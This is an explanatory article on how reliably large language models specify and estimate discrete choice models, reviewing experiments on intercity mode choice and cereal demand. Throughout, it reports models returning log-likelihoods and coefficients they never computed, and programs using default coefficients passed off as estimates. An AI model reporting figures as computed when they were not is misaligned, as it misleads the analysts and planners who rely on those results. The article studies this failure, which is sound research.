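# How reliable are statistical models specified and estimated by large language models?

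## What does it take to specify and estimate a statistical model?

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how data arise, with some unknown numbers, called parameters, that are estimated from the data. Analysts use such models to explain past behaviour and to forecast the effects of a change, such as a new train fare. Specifying a model means choosing its mathematical form, including which variables and parameters it contains, how the variables enter and which distribution the errors follow. Estimating it means computing the parameter values that best fit the data under that form. The analyst then has to interpret the estimates, judging what they mean and whether they are credible. People now hand all of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes in a single request.

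The running example here comes from discrete choice modelling, the branch of statistics that deals with choices among a few distinct options. The free software Apollo includes a synthetic data set of 500 travellers. Each made two trips between cities, which gives 1,000 choices among car, bus, air and rail. Every traveller had at least two of the four available. The data include travel time in minutes, cost in pounds and, for every mode except the car, the time needed to reach the station or airport. They also include the traveller's sex and income, and whether the trip was for business. In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2026) gave this data set to twelve language models.

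### Writing the model down

A choice modeller starts by giving each option a score, its utility. A simple version for the four modes is

V_j = ASC_j + b_time × time_j + b_cost × cost_j

where j stands for one mode. The coefficients b_time and b_cost measure how much one more minute or one more pound changes the utility, and both should come out negative. ASC_j is the alternative-specific constant, a parameter for one option that captures its average appeal beyond the measured variables. In TFResource's *Chapter 4 The Multinomial Logit Model*, part of an online manual on travel forecasting, the examples of what a constant absorbs are comfort, safety, privacy and reliability.

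The multinomial logit model turns these scores into the probability that a person picks each option:

P_j = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k)

The sum runs over all the options available to that person. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The following example works through one trip by hand, using the invented values b_time = −0.01 and b_cost = −0.04.

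| Mode | Constant | Time (min) | Cost (£) | Utility | exp(utility) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | 300 | 50 | −5.0 | 0.0067 | 0.25 |
| Bus | −1.0 | 360 | 25 | −5.6 | 0.0037 | 0.14 |
| Air | −0.8 | 80 | 90 | −5.2 | 0.0055 | 0.20 |
| Rail | −0.4 | 150 | 65 | −4.5 | 0.0111 | 0.41 |

The utility of the bus is −1.0 − 0.01 × 360 − 0.04 × 25 = −5.6, and its exponential is about 0.0037. The exponentials of the four utilities sum to about 0.0271, so the probability of choosing the bus is 0.0037 / 0.0271, or about 0.14.

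If the rail fare rises by £10, rail's probability drops from 0.41 to 0.32, and the probabilities of the other three modes each rise by the same 16%. These increases are equal because of the specification. The logit formula assumes that the unmeasured part of utility is independent across options, with the same bell-like (Gumbel) distribution for each. This assumption is sometimes absurd. TFResource gives the classic case of a commuter who drives with probability two-thirds and takes a blue bus with probability one-third. If a red bus that is otherwise identical is added, the probability of driving should stay at two-thirds, but the multinomial logit lowers it to one-half. The fitting procedure won't flag this, so somebody has to notice that two of the options are near-copies.

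The car's constant in the table is zero because only differences in utility affect the probabilities. Adding 3 to all four constants would leave the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data could favour one set of constants over the other. A model is identified when the data can determine a unique value for every parameter. Normalising the car's constant to zero restores identification, because each remaining constant then measures appeal relative to the car. Any other mode could serve as the base instead. This redundancy is old and well understood, and *On The Overspecification of Multinomial and Nested Logit Models* examines its effect on the fit.

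A modeller can specify a model in many ways even with this small data set. Suppose time, cost and access time can each enter with one coefficient shared across modes or a separate one for each mode, and either untransformed or as a logarithm. That gives 64 combinations. Suppose also that each of the three traveller characteristics may or may not alter the effect of time, and likewise the effect of cost. That gives another 64, for a total of 64 × 64 = 4,096 specifications. Considering other error distributions would add more.

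### Finding the numbers

To estimate the parameters, a program searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable. For each choice, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the mode the traveller chose, then adds up these logarithms to get the log-likelihood, LL. LL is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A traveller in the table who took the train would contribute ln(0.41), or −0.89, while one who took the bus would contribute −1.99, because the formula gives the bus a lower probability.

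TFResource shows the search on a sample small enough to follow, three people choosing between car and bus with travel time as the only variable:

- one took the car, at 30 minutes against 50 by bus
- one took the car although it was slower, 20 minutes against 10
- one took the bus, at 30 minutes against 40 by car

With a time coefficient of zero, every choice has probability one-half and the log-likelihood is −2.08. As the coefficient becomes negative, the log-likelihood rises to a peak of −1.73 at a coefficient of −0.076, which is therefore the estimate. At a coefficient of −0.2, the log-likelihood falls to −2.27, because such a strong dislike of slow travel makes one person's choice of the slower car very improbable.

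The same search on the 1,000 intercity choices needs software. Apollo's *MNL RP output* is the printout of one such fit. The specification has nine parameters, made up of a separate time coefficient for each mode, one coefficient for cost, one for access time and three free constants. The search began at a log-likelihood of −1,170.86, the value when all available modes are equally likely, and reached −1,025.76 after eight steps. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the modes people actually chose rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Because people's choices are noisy, even a correct model often fails to predict them.

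A fitting algorithm converges when it reaches a stable optimum. The Apollo printout contains two kinds of evidence for convergence. The first is a message that the search stopped because further steps would barely have changed the log-likelihood. The second is a check showing that the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction from the stopping point, as it should at a maximum.

Extra parameters can only raise the best attainable log-likelihood, even when they describe nothing real. Analysts therefore compare specifications on scores that charge for each parameter:

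AIC = 2k − 2LL

BIC = k ln(N) − 2LL

Here k is the number of estimated parameters and N is the number of observations. Lower is better for both criteria. For the fit above, AIC is 2 × 9 + 2 × 1,025.76 = 2,069.5, and BIC is 2,113.7 if N is the 1,000 choices. If N is the 500 travellers instead, BIC is about 2,107, so honest analysts can report different BICs for the same fit.

AIC and BIC can also rank models differently. With 1,000 observations, an additional parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve AIC, and by more than about 3.5 to improve BIC. A variable that adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood by 2 therefore improves AIC but worsens BIC. Which model is best depends on the criterion, which requests for the best model often don't specify.

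### Reading the result

Modellers usually check the signs first, since a positive cost coefficient would mean that travellers like paying more. Then they check ratios such as the value of time, which is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. This is the amount a traveller would pay to save one minute. In the worked table it is 0.01/0.04, or £0.25 a minute, which is £15 an hour.

The coefficients in the Apollo printout imply that saving an hour of travel time is worth about £6 by car, £16 by bus, £20 by rail and £37 by air. A specification with one common time coefficient would have produced a single figure from the same trips. The values may differ because a minute on a plane is more unpleasant than a minute in one's own car, or because people in a hurry fly. The coefficients are consistent with either explanation, so a transport planner who wants to estimate the monetary value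 of a faster train has to decide which one to believe.

An implausible ratio of coefficients can also lead the modeller to revise the specification. TFResource's *Chapter 5 Data Assembly and Estimation of Simple Multinomial Logit Models* fits commuting data from the San Francisco Bay Area and gets a value of time of 6.24 cents a minute, or $3.75 an hour, where the average wage was about $21.20 an hour. The coefficients have the right signs and the fit converged, but the chapter treats the value as probably too low and goes on to richer specifications.

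### How a language model comes into it

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, again with the multinomial logit formula, which machine learning researchers call softmax. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

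The program divides the scores by a number called the sampling temperature before converting them to probabilities. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the leading token has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.67 at 1 and 0.62 at 1.2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the output more varied and less repeatable. A script that Sfeir and colleagues published for querying open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, sets the temperature at 1.2, which is fairly high for a task in which changing one word can change the specification.

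Estimation depends more on what happens to the text afterwards. In a completion, a language model returns text or code without running anything. An agent is a language model that can run code, read the output and revise its work. The same language model can be used either way, depending on the software around it. *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* (2026) describes a design in which the language model may translate an instruction into a specification or code, while a separate statistical tool does all the numerical estimation.

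A completion and a code-running agent can also perform differently when no one asks for coefficients. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) compared the two at predicting how much people think a lottery is worth. They did almost equally well on real experimental responses, but the agent came substantially closer to the truth on simulated data from many other possible patterns of valuation. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore treat the language model's version, the prompt, the computing budget and the rule for handling failures as parts of the procedure being tested. A study that reports only that it used ChatGPT leaves most of that procedure unspecified.

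A completion can still return a full table of results. Published tables of choice models look much alike. Time and cost have negative coefficients, the standard errors are some fraction of the estimates, and the log-likelihood for 1,000 choices among four modes tends to be near −1,000. A language model trained on many such tables gives high probability to digits that fit the pattern. But the correct digits for a particular data set depend on a thousand probabilities, recomputed at every step of the search. A language model could conceivably work through the three-traveller example in writing, but a completion that prints estimates for the intercity data has almost certainly skipped the calculation. The result is a fabricated estimate, a number presented as if it had been computed when it was not.

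Internal consistency is weak evidence against fabrication. If a language model makes up a log-likelihood of −1,012.40 for a statistical model with nine parameters, it can easily calculate the corresponding AIC, 2,042.80, and the two figures in the table will agree.

### Where "find the best model" can fail

In two of their experiments, Sfeir and colleagues asked language models, in a single request, to understand the data, build and estimate statistical models until they found the best one, and report its parameters. This process can go wrong at five points.

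- Data preparation. In one common layout, which TFResource describes, a zero in the travel-time column means that the mode was unavailable. Code that overlooks this treats the missing mode as an instantaneous journey. In the intercity data, 248 of the 1,000 trips had no flight on offer.
- Specification. The proposed form may lack the constants, include one too many, or impose an error distribution that does not suit the options.
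- Code. In Apollo's *Model file examples*, each mode's utility is one line that names that mode's own time and cost columns. Put the bus times into the rail line and the program will still run and print a tidy table. This is a silent error, a mistake that leaves code running without warnings and output looking plausible.
- Optimisation. The search may stop before it reaches a stable optimum, or there may be no unique optimum to reach, and software can print its last values anyway.
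- Reporting. The final text may carry figures from an earlier run, figures in the wrong units, or figures that no program ever produced. People slip here too: the TFResource chapter converts its 6.24 cents a minute into $6.26 an hour.

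## What happened when twelve language models were asked to build choice models?

The study behind the running example comes from the University of Leeds and TU Delft, and it exists in two versions. In a preprint of September 2025, Sfeir and colleagues tested thirteen language models from six families:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini-high
- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus
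- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and its open-weight Gemma 3
- DeepSeek R1
- Meta's Llama 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout

For the 2026 version in the *Journal of Choice Modelling*, Sfeir and colleagues cut the list to twelve models from seven families. They dropped GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, replaced DeepSeek R1 with the newer DeepSeek V3.2, and added Mistral's Le Chat. Most of the numbers below describe the earlier list of thirteen models.

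### The five experiments

| Experiment | What the model received | Prompt | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and data dictionary | Zero-shot | Suggest and estimate |
| 2 | Data and data dictionary | Step-by-step | Suggest and estimate |
| 3 | Data and data dictionary | Zero-shot | Suggest |
| 4 | Data and data dictionary | Step-by-step | Suggest |
| 5 | Data dictionary only | Zero-shot | Suggest |

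A data dictionary lists the variables and explains what each one means. A zero-shot prompt states the task without examples or a procedure. In this study's zero-shot prompt, the language model was told that it was a choice modeller with over 20 years of experience and was asked for the best multinomial logit specification. The step-by-step prompt, called chain-of-thought in the study, laid out a workflow. In Experiment 4 the workflow had eight steps, and the language model had to look at the distributions, mode shares, correlations and some cross-tabulations before it proposed anything. The workflow in Experiment 2 was shorter and went almost straight to modelling.

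Every prompt invited non-linear effects and interactions with traveller characteristics, but none mentioned alternative-specific constants. Sfeir and colleagues describe their step-by-step template as including behavioural constraints, such as a negative effect of cost, but the prompts they print ask only for "theoretical plausibility". The language models therefore had to supply the constants and the expected signs of the effects from their own knowledge of the field, which makes the test harder and more informative.

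The researchers mostly used the ordinary chat websites, with memory switched off or with new accounts. They sent each prompt to each model once and kept whatever came back. Then they fitted every proposed specification themselves, outside the language model. This re-estimation is the study's best feature, because it lets them check the reported numbers and score proposals that came without any. They set aside any specification that lacked constants, failed to converge or gave a positive coefficient for time or cost.

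### Only o3's estimates held up

The three Llama models took no part in the experiments that supplied data because their interface could not accept a file. That left ten of the 2025 models to attempt estimation in Experiments 1 and 2. Only o3, which wrote and ran Python code and reported the output, gave results that matched what Sfeir and colleagues got when they estimated the same specifications. Every other model either estimated its own specification wrongly or returned log-likelihoods, coefficients and standard errors that the researchers could not reproduce.

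The language model o3 tried three specifications with the zero-shot prompt and five with the step-by-step prompt, and it chose the same one both times. Its seven parameters are one coefficient each for time, cost and access time, three constants, and an interaction that lets business travellers weigh time differently. The log-likelihood is −981.80. The value of time in the study's table is about £0.20 a minute, or £12 an hour.

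Removing the business-travel interaction leaves six parameters and lowers the log-likelihood by 49 points, to −1,030.97. Giving each mode its own time coefficient, as in the Apollo printout, adds three parameters to that six-parameter model and raises the log-likelihood by only about 5 points. A modeller who thinks of business travel early will therefore seem to do well on these data, whatever else is in the model.

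Sfeir and colleagues attribute the invented results to the lack of code execution rather than weak reasoning. That is plausible for models that only returned text, but it may not explain o4-mini-high's results. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) announced that both models could analyse uploaded files with Python inside ChatGPT. If o4-mini-high had that tool during the experiments, having it was not enough, because the model either didn't use it or used it badly. The study made only one attempt per prompt, so it can't show whether o4-mini-high usually fails at this or failed by chance. Testing the same language model with code execution switched on and off would help separate the effect of the missing tool from that of weak reasoning.

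A second reading by Sfeir and colleagues looks weaker. They note that the best specifications in Experiment 3 fit slightly better than those in Experiments 1 and 2, and suggest that a language model relieved of estimation can put more of its capacity into specification. The comparison sets o3 alone against the best of ten models. Since o3 also took part in the suggestion experiments, it can be compared with itself:

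| o3's best score | Suggest and estimate (1 and 2) | Suggest (3) | Suggest (4) | Suggest (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1,977.61 | 1,984.74 | 1,979.23 | 1,990.98 |
| BIC | 2,011.96 | 2,058.36 | 2,023.40 | 2,054.78 |

o3 did best on both criteria when it had to estimate models as well as suggest them. Its specifications were also simpler in that case, averaging 6.0 parameters against 7.9 when it only made suggestions. The researchers attribute the simpler models to divided attention. A more mundane explanation is that a modeller who can see the fit stops adding parameters that improve it too little.

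### What the models proposed

The language models proposed 169 specifications in Experiments 3, 4 and 5. The breakdown below is a count of the flags in Sfeir and colleagues' tables.

| Experiment | Proposed | No constants | Did not converge | Positive time or cost coefficient | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (data, zero-shot) | 51 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 35 |
| 4 (data, step-by-step) | 52 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 42 |
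| 5 (dictionary only, zero-shot) | 66 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 55 |

One of the eleven specifications without constants in Experiment 3 also failed to converge. In total, 37 of the 169 specifications (22%) were unusable. Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o produced 30 of them, while o3, GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet produced none.

| Model | Proposed | Converged | Usable | Best log-likelihood | Best AIC |
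|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 100% | 6 | −969.73 | 1,973.46 |
| o4-mini-high | 15 | 100% | 14 | −981.12 | 1,980.24 |
| o3 | 14 | 100% | 14 | −977.37 | 1,979.23 |
| GPT-4.5 | 14 | 100% | 14 | −974.95 | 1,966.22 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 19 | 89% | 17 | −972.40 | 1,960.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 18 | −967.53 | 1,963.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 76% | 15 | −978.15 | 1,977.61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17 | 76% | 8 | −982.10 | 1,978.20 |
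| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 100% | 11 | −968.29 | 1,966.59 |
| Gemma 3 | 13 | 31% | 4 | −998.60 | 2,033.39 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 100% | 4 | −991.85 | 2,021.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 100% | 3 | −1,021.96 | 2,057.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 | 80% | 4 | −981.98 | 1,997.96 |

Many of these proposals are the same textbook model, which has six parameters and a fit of −1,030.97. It appears twenty times across the three experiments, from ten different language models. Including it is sensible, because a modeller wants a simple baseline for comparison. The language models differed more in what they added to the baseline. Claude 4 Sonnet included the most traveller characteristics, averaging 1.22 per specification, while DeepSeek R1 used very few. Separate coefficients for each mode made up 77% of GPT-4o's parameters.

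Sfeir and colleagues correctly conclude that the Claude models explored more widely than the others, but the column they cite as evidence contains an error. It is labelled as the average number of specifications but gives the average of the specification labels, so a model that proposed S1 to S5 in one reply would get 3 instead of 5. The true averages per experiment are 7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4 for GPT-4o, not the printed 4.05 and 2.58, so the gap is wider than published.

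#### Missing constants

GPT-4o left the constants out of all five specifications it proposed in Experiment 3, and DeepSeek R1 left them out of all six. With the step-by-step prompt, both models included them every time. That prompt may have helped by making the models look at each mode's share of trips, which is roughly the information a constant carries, but GPT-4o also included constants in Experiment 5, where the prompt was zero-shot and there were no data. GPT-4o's five omissions in Experiment 3 came in a single reply, and a language model that starts a list of specifications in one style tends to continue in it, so they are closer to one observation than to five. A second run might have produced a different result.

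Sfeir and colleagues also overstate how much omitting the constants worsened fit. They write that specifications without constants had "far inferior fit", but this was true of only two of GPT-4o's five, at −1,106.23 and −1,123.26. The other three fit slightly better than the six-parameter textbook model and also had better AICs. One of DeepSeek R1's specifications without constants reached −963.94, better than every usable specification in the experiment. Enough other coefficients can partly make up for missing constants, so a good fit doesn't show that a specification includes them.

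#### Failed convergence

All the specifications that the four OpenAI models, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed in these experiments converged. Two of Claude 4 Opus's 19 specifications did not converge, nor did four of DeepSeek R1's 17 and five of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 21.

Gemma 3's results were unusual. All four of its zero-shot specifications converged in Experiment 3, but none of the four did in Experiment 4, which used a more helpful prompt. It also produced no usable specification in Experiment 5. Based on the parameter counts, some of the failed specifications appear to have contained redundant parameters.

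A model that counts as converged may also still be faulty. One of DeepSeek R1's specifications in Experiment 4 counts as converged with a log-likelihood of −1,499.58, but the Apollo printout gives −1,170.86 for treating all the available modes as equally likely. Any ordinary logit can match that second figure by setting its coefficients to zero, so its true maximum cannot be lower. Either the search stopped in the wrong place or something was wrong with the specification or its code.

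#### Positive time or cost coefficients

Six specifications implied that some travellers prefer longer or more expensive trips. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed three of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 proposed one each. One of the Gemini specifications had 26 parameters and the best log-likelihood in Experiment 4, −960.07.

In each of the three suggestion experiments, the specification with the best log-likelihood was one the researchers rejected. In Experiment 3 it was DeepSeek R1's model without constants, in Experiment 4 it was Gemini's model with a wrong sign, and in Experiment 5 it was a Gemma 3 model that had not converged, with a log-likelihood of −955.06. An automatic procedure that selected specifications by log-likelihood alone would have chosen a rejected model in all three experiments.

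### Which specification was best?

In the preprint, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best usable log-likelihood, −967.53, from Experiment 4. In the journal version, DeepSeek V3.2 took the lead with a specification that reached −956.68, which it proposed from the data dictionary alone. The best result of its predecessor, DeepSeek R1, had been −982.10. Replacing one model version moved DeepSeek from the bottom of the closed-weight ranking to the top, which is a reason not to put much weight on the study's ranking of companies.

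Whether DeepSeek's specification is the best depends on the criterion. It has 16 parameters, while the main alternative, which Claude 4 Opus proposed in Experiment 5, has 8.

| Specification | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16 | −956.68 | 1,945.4 | 2,023.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 8 | −972.40 | 1,960.8 | 2,000.1 |

The eight additional parameters in DeepSeek's specification raise the log-likelihood by 15.7, which is more than the 8 needed to improve AIC but less than the roughly 28 needed to improve BIC. The prompts for the suggestion experiments didn't specify a criterion, so either specification is defensible.

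Neither specification can be the true one. The simulated choices came from a cross-nested logit, a model in which options belong to overlapping groups and the unmeasured appeal of options in the same group is correlated. For example, rail might share one group with air and another with the bus. The prompts allowed only multinomial logit, which rules out this correlation. Sfeir and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately, as a proof of concept, but it means the scores only rank approximations to the true model. Some of the extra parameters in the larger specifications may be compensating for correlation that a multinomial logit cannot represent directly. The restriction also means we can't tell whether any of the language models would have noticed that multinomial logit was the wrong family.

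Because the data were simulated, the true average value of time is known, which it isn't for most real data sets. For most of the language models, the values of time from the usable specifications were close to the truth, with little spread. This is better evidence of quality than log-likelihood, because it tests the quantity a transport planner would use. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the best AIC in the preprint, produced a wider spread, with some very high values. In some of those specifications the cost coefficient was statistically insignificant. The value of time is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, so it is unreliable when the cost coefficient might be close to zero.

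The study did not score forecasts. This is a gap because the wrong error distribution matters most when the model predicts which alternatives travellers will switch to after a fare change.

### Do step-by-step prompts and less data help?

The evidence that the step-by-step prompt helped is fairly good. Seven language models produced usable specifications in both Experiment 3 and Experiment 4, and all seven achieved a better AIC with the step-by-step prompt. If the prompt made no difference, the chance of all seven improving would be about 1 in 128. On BIC, five of the seven improved, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse. Gemma 3 went from four usable specifications to none with the step-by-step prompt. The prompt also changed the language model's assigned role from choice modeller to transportation economist, so the steps may not account for all of the improvement.

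The claim that "less can be more" is less well supported. Four language models, GPT-4o, o4-mini-high, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek R1, achieved their best log-likelihood in Experiment 5, which gave them only the data dictionary. Sfeir and colleagues suggest that withholding the data lets a model focus on behavioural theory.

The fair comparison is with Experiment 3, which used nearly the same zero-shot prompt but supplied the data. Of the ten language models that took part in both experiments, six did better without the data and four did worse, by both log-likelihood and AIC. Chance alone would often produce such a split. Two of the six, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, count as improvements only because the researchers had discarded all of these two models' Experiment 3 specifications for lack of constants. A discarded DeepSeek R1 specification had a log-likelihood of −963.94, a much better fit than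 the −982.10 the model achieved without the data.

These comparisons are also doubtful because each rests on a single run per model, and fit is measured on the same 1,000 choices used to estimate the coefficients. The researchers also picked the best specification in each batch after fitting all of them. A user who gave Claude 4 Opus only the dictionary might receive seven proposals and would still need the data to find out that the fourth was the best.

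Familiarity with the data may also have helped the language models. Apollo's *Simulated dataset of mode choice* publicly documents the variables. The study used the 1,000 of its 8,000 choices that represent actual trips. A language model could have seen this documentation, or worked examples based on the data, during training. If so, the dictionary might have been enough for it to recall a specification that suits these travellers. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a private data set would have ruled it out.

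In Experiment 5, most of the language models proposed specifications about as good with the dictionary alone as with the data in hand. This is useful for modellers whose data are confidential, but it does not show that withholding data makes the language models' reasoning stronger.

### Five runs instead of one

The journal version partly addresses the concern about single runs. Sfeir and colleagues sent the Experiment 5 prompt to each language model five times under fixed settings and re-estimated everything the models returned. They chose this experiment because it had produced several of the best results and because all the language models worked under the same conditions, receiving and returning only text, without tools.

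The Claude models and Mistral's Le Chat proposed the most specifications, and few of them were faulty. A high proportion of the specifications from o3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also usable. Llama and Gemma proposed fewer, and a larger share of them failed. The log-likelihoods varied between runs of the same language model, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

The repeats make the ranking within Experiment 5 more credible, but not the comparisons between experiments, because the researchers didn't repeat the other four. To show that withholding data helps, they would also need to know how much the results of Experiment 3 vary.

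The log-likelihood distributions can also mislead because they pool every usable specification. A language model that starts with two simple baselines lowers its median and looks worse than one that goes directly to an elaborate specification. A user who wants one good model would care more about the best specification in each run and how often a run produces no usable specification.

Differences in how the models were run may partly explain the open-weight models' poor results. The researchers ran Llama and Gemma through APIs, with the high sampling temperature in their published script and a cap on reply length, while they ran the closed-weight models on the companies' own websites with the companies' settings. Sfeir and colleagues warn against treating the result as a limit of open-weight models in general. Llama also did better in the single runs of Experiment 5 than the study's summary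 suggests. Eleven of the twelve Llama specifications were usable, and the best one from Llama 4 Scout had a better log-likelihood and AIC than the best from GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### A baseline from 2024 and 2025

Sfeir and colleagues conclude that language models should support choice modellers, not work autonomously. The evidence supports this conclusion for the models they tested, since nearly all of them failed at estimation and about a fifth of the proposed specifications were unusable even when a human did the fitting.

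The language models tested date from 2024 and 2025, though, and the study is now a baseline. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT, so nobody can repeat the one successful case in its original setting. The ability to run code is also no longer rare among language models. *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* describes a design that leaves estimation to a statistical tool and lets the user ask for models beyond multinomial logit, such as mixed logit, which allows tastes to differ between people.

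Having someone other than the language model re-estimate every specification is the part of the study most worth keeping. This requires a complete written specification, which newer agents don't always leave behind. When Fudenberg and colleagues classified the models that an agent had fitted to simulated market shares, they searched its source code, execution records and saved estimates, but still could not determine the specification for four of the fits.

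## Why do language models report estimates they never computed?

Sfeir and colleagues could reproduce only o3's estimates. Their re-estimation showed that the other language models' figures were wrong, but not where they came from. The origin matters because different causes need different remedies. Suppose a report on the intercity trips gives −0.040 as the estimated cost coefficient, but no fit returned that value. The number could have come about in four ways.

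| Kind of false estimate | Where the −0.040 came from | What the files of the run contain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | The language model generated digits that looked right | No program that computes a cost coefficient |
| Default coefficient | A program used a starting value that no fit replaced | −0.040 typed into the code |
| Recalled finding | A published analysis in the training data | No fit, though the value matches the literature |
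| Miscopied output | A program printed −0.014 and the report changed it | The correct value in the log |

When a language model invents an estimate, it continues the text with a plausible number without calculating it. The leading digit may carry some information, because cost coefficients in pounds tend to fall within a certain range, but the later digits carry none and would probably be different in a second run.

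Fitting code contains default coefficients because a numerical search needs starting values. These are often zero or a round number with the expected sign, and the fit should overwrite them. If the fit never runs, or if it crashes and the program continues, the defaults remain where the estimates should be.

A model is most likely to recall an estimate when the data are well known, such as a teaching data set whose published results appear many times in the training text. The recalled coefficient can be correct for the published specification but wrong for the one in the report, which may contain an extra interaction. If the two specifications match, independent re-estimation will confirm the number, even though the model's claim to have computed it is false. The same request will fail on private data, where the model has no published results to recall.

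Copying errors happen because a language model usually reads a program's printout and then writes the report itself, and it can change a digit when copying.

### The same model with and without code

The best measurement of default coefficients comes from Fudenberg and colleagues, who followed their lottery experiment with one on consumer demand. Each market has 24 breakfast cereals, described by price, sugar content and whether they are "mushy". The task is to predict each cereal's share of purchases and the share of consumers who choose none.

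They gave this task to Claude Sonnet 5.5 in two forms. As a completion, the model returned a Python program in a single reply, without tools and with its reasoning at the lowest setting. As an agent, it could run Python on the data for up to 20 rounds before returning a program. The same request was used in both forms and asked for the best prediction algorithm the model could develop from the supplied data, including any fitting steps.

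The researchers then ran the returned programs, which were allowed to estimate parameters during that run. The language model therefore only had to write a program that would do the fitting, without running anything itself.

Fudenberg and colleagues drew 200 simulated demand systems in which utility always falls as price rises and tastes differ between consumers. In the main comparison, each system supplied 100 noise-free markets to learn from and another 100 for scoring. For real data, they used a public teaching data set of cereal sales from 94 markets in 47 cities. They held out a fifth of the cities at a time and repeated this five times, which gave 25 fits.

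| What the returned program did | Completion, simulated markets | Completion, real cereal data | Agent, real cereal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated its parameters | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Used fixed or default coefficients | 167 | 11 | 0 |
| Failed | 32 | 14 | 0 |

Some of the completion's programs defined a fitting routine and never called it. Others left an empty placeholder where the training data should have been. This invented fragment has both faults:

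```python
markets = []                    # training data go here
beta = [-3.0, -1.0, 0.1, 0.2]   # starting values

def fit(markets, beta):
    ...                         # a correct least-squares fit

def predict_shares(market):
    ...                         # logit shares computed from beta
```

Python stores a function when it reads the definition and runs it only when another line calls it. No line here calls `fit`, so `predict_shares` still uses the starting values. The program returns 25 positive shares that add up to one, with no warning. Somebody skimming the code would see a sensible fitting function and might assume it had run. An agent might catch this silent error by running the program and looking at the predictions.

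#### How large the errors were

Fudenberg and colleagues reported each procedure's mean squared error as a fraction of that of a baseline that gives every cereal the same share. They also scored price elasticities, the percentage change in a product's share when its own price (own-price elasticity) or a competitor's price (cross-price elasticity) rises by 1%.

| Procedure (100 simulated markets) | Shares | Own-price elasticities | Cross-price elasticities |
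|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.871 | 0.653 | 0.884 |
| Multinomial logit, fitted | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.267 |
| Mixed logit, fitted | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.416 |
| Agent | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.106 |

The completion's made-up coefficients were a bigger problem than its specifications. In 59% of cases it used a logit that averages over consumers with different tastes, which is the broad family of models used to generate the data. The multinomial logit in the table is cruder, with only four parameters, but the researchers fitted it, and its error on shares was about a fifth of the completion's.

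Crashes don't explain the gap either. On the 168 demand systems where both programs worked, the error was 0.845 for the completion and 0.019 for the agent. Increasing the number of markets from 50 to 200 reduced the agent's error from 0.081 to 0.024 but didn't help the completion, whose error went from 0.880 to 0.907.

On the real cereal data, the agent's error was 30% lower than the baseline's. In 23 of its 25 fits, it used an ordinary logit with a separate intercept for each cereal. The completion's error was about 21% higher than the baseline's. Fudenberg and colleagues gave failed programs the baseline's predictions, so all of that excess came from the 11 programs that ran with default coefficients.

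#### How far the result generalises

In the main comparison, the agent also had a higher reasoning setting than the completion, so a fairer comparison gives both the same high setting. The extra reasoning helped the completion, but most of the gap remained. The completion's error on the simulated shares was 0.634, compared with 0.026 for the agent, and on the real data it only matched the baseline.

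Completions don't always skip estimation. In the lottery task, 72 of 100 programs from Claude Sonnet 5.5 estimated their parameters, though half of those used only some of the observations. The 72 programs had an error of 0.206, compared with 0.659 for the 28 with fixed coefficients. All 100 programs from Claude Opus 5.5 did some estimation. The size of the data may partly explain the difference between the tasks. The lottery data contain 400 numbers, which a reply can easily repeat inside its code, while the data for 100 cereal markets contain 9,700. Fudenberg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

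Explicitly asking for estimation does little to prevent default coefficients. In the lottery task, a prompt that cast Sonnet 5.5 as an econometrician and told it to choose an economic model and "estimate its parameters" produced estimation in 75 of 100 programs, compared with 72 for the neutral prompt. Casting it as a data scientist, with no added instruction, produced estimation in 99.

The experiment counts what the programs did, not how often the language model claimed to have fitted something. A default coefficient in readable code is a defect, but it becomes a fabricated estimate when a report lists it under "estimates".

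### Why training favours an answer

A language model could state that it has not fitted anything, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation discourage such admissions. They trace false statements that arise from the initial training on large amounts of text to classification errors. A language model that cannot distinguish valid statements from invalid ones will sometimes generate invalid ones. For example, a language model that has not computed a log-likelihood has no basis for choosing between −981.80 and −984.31.

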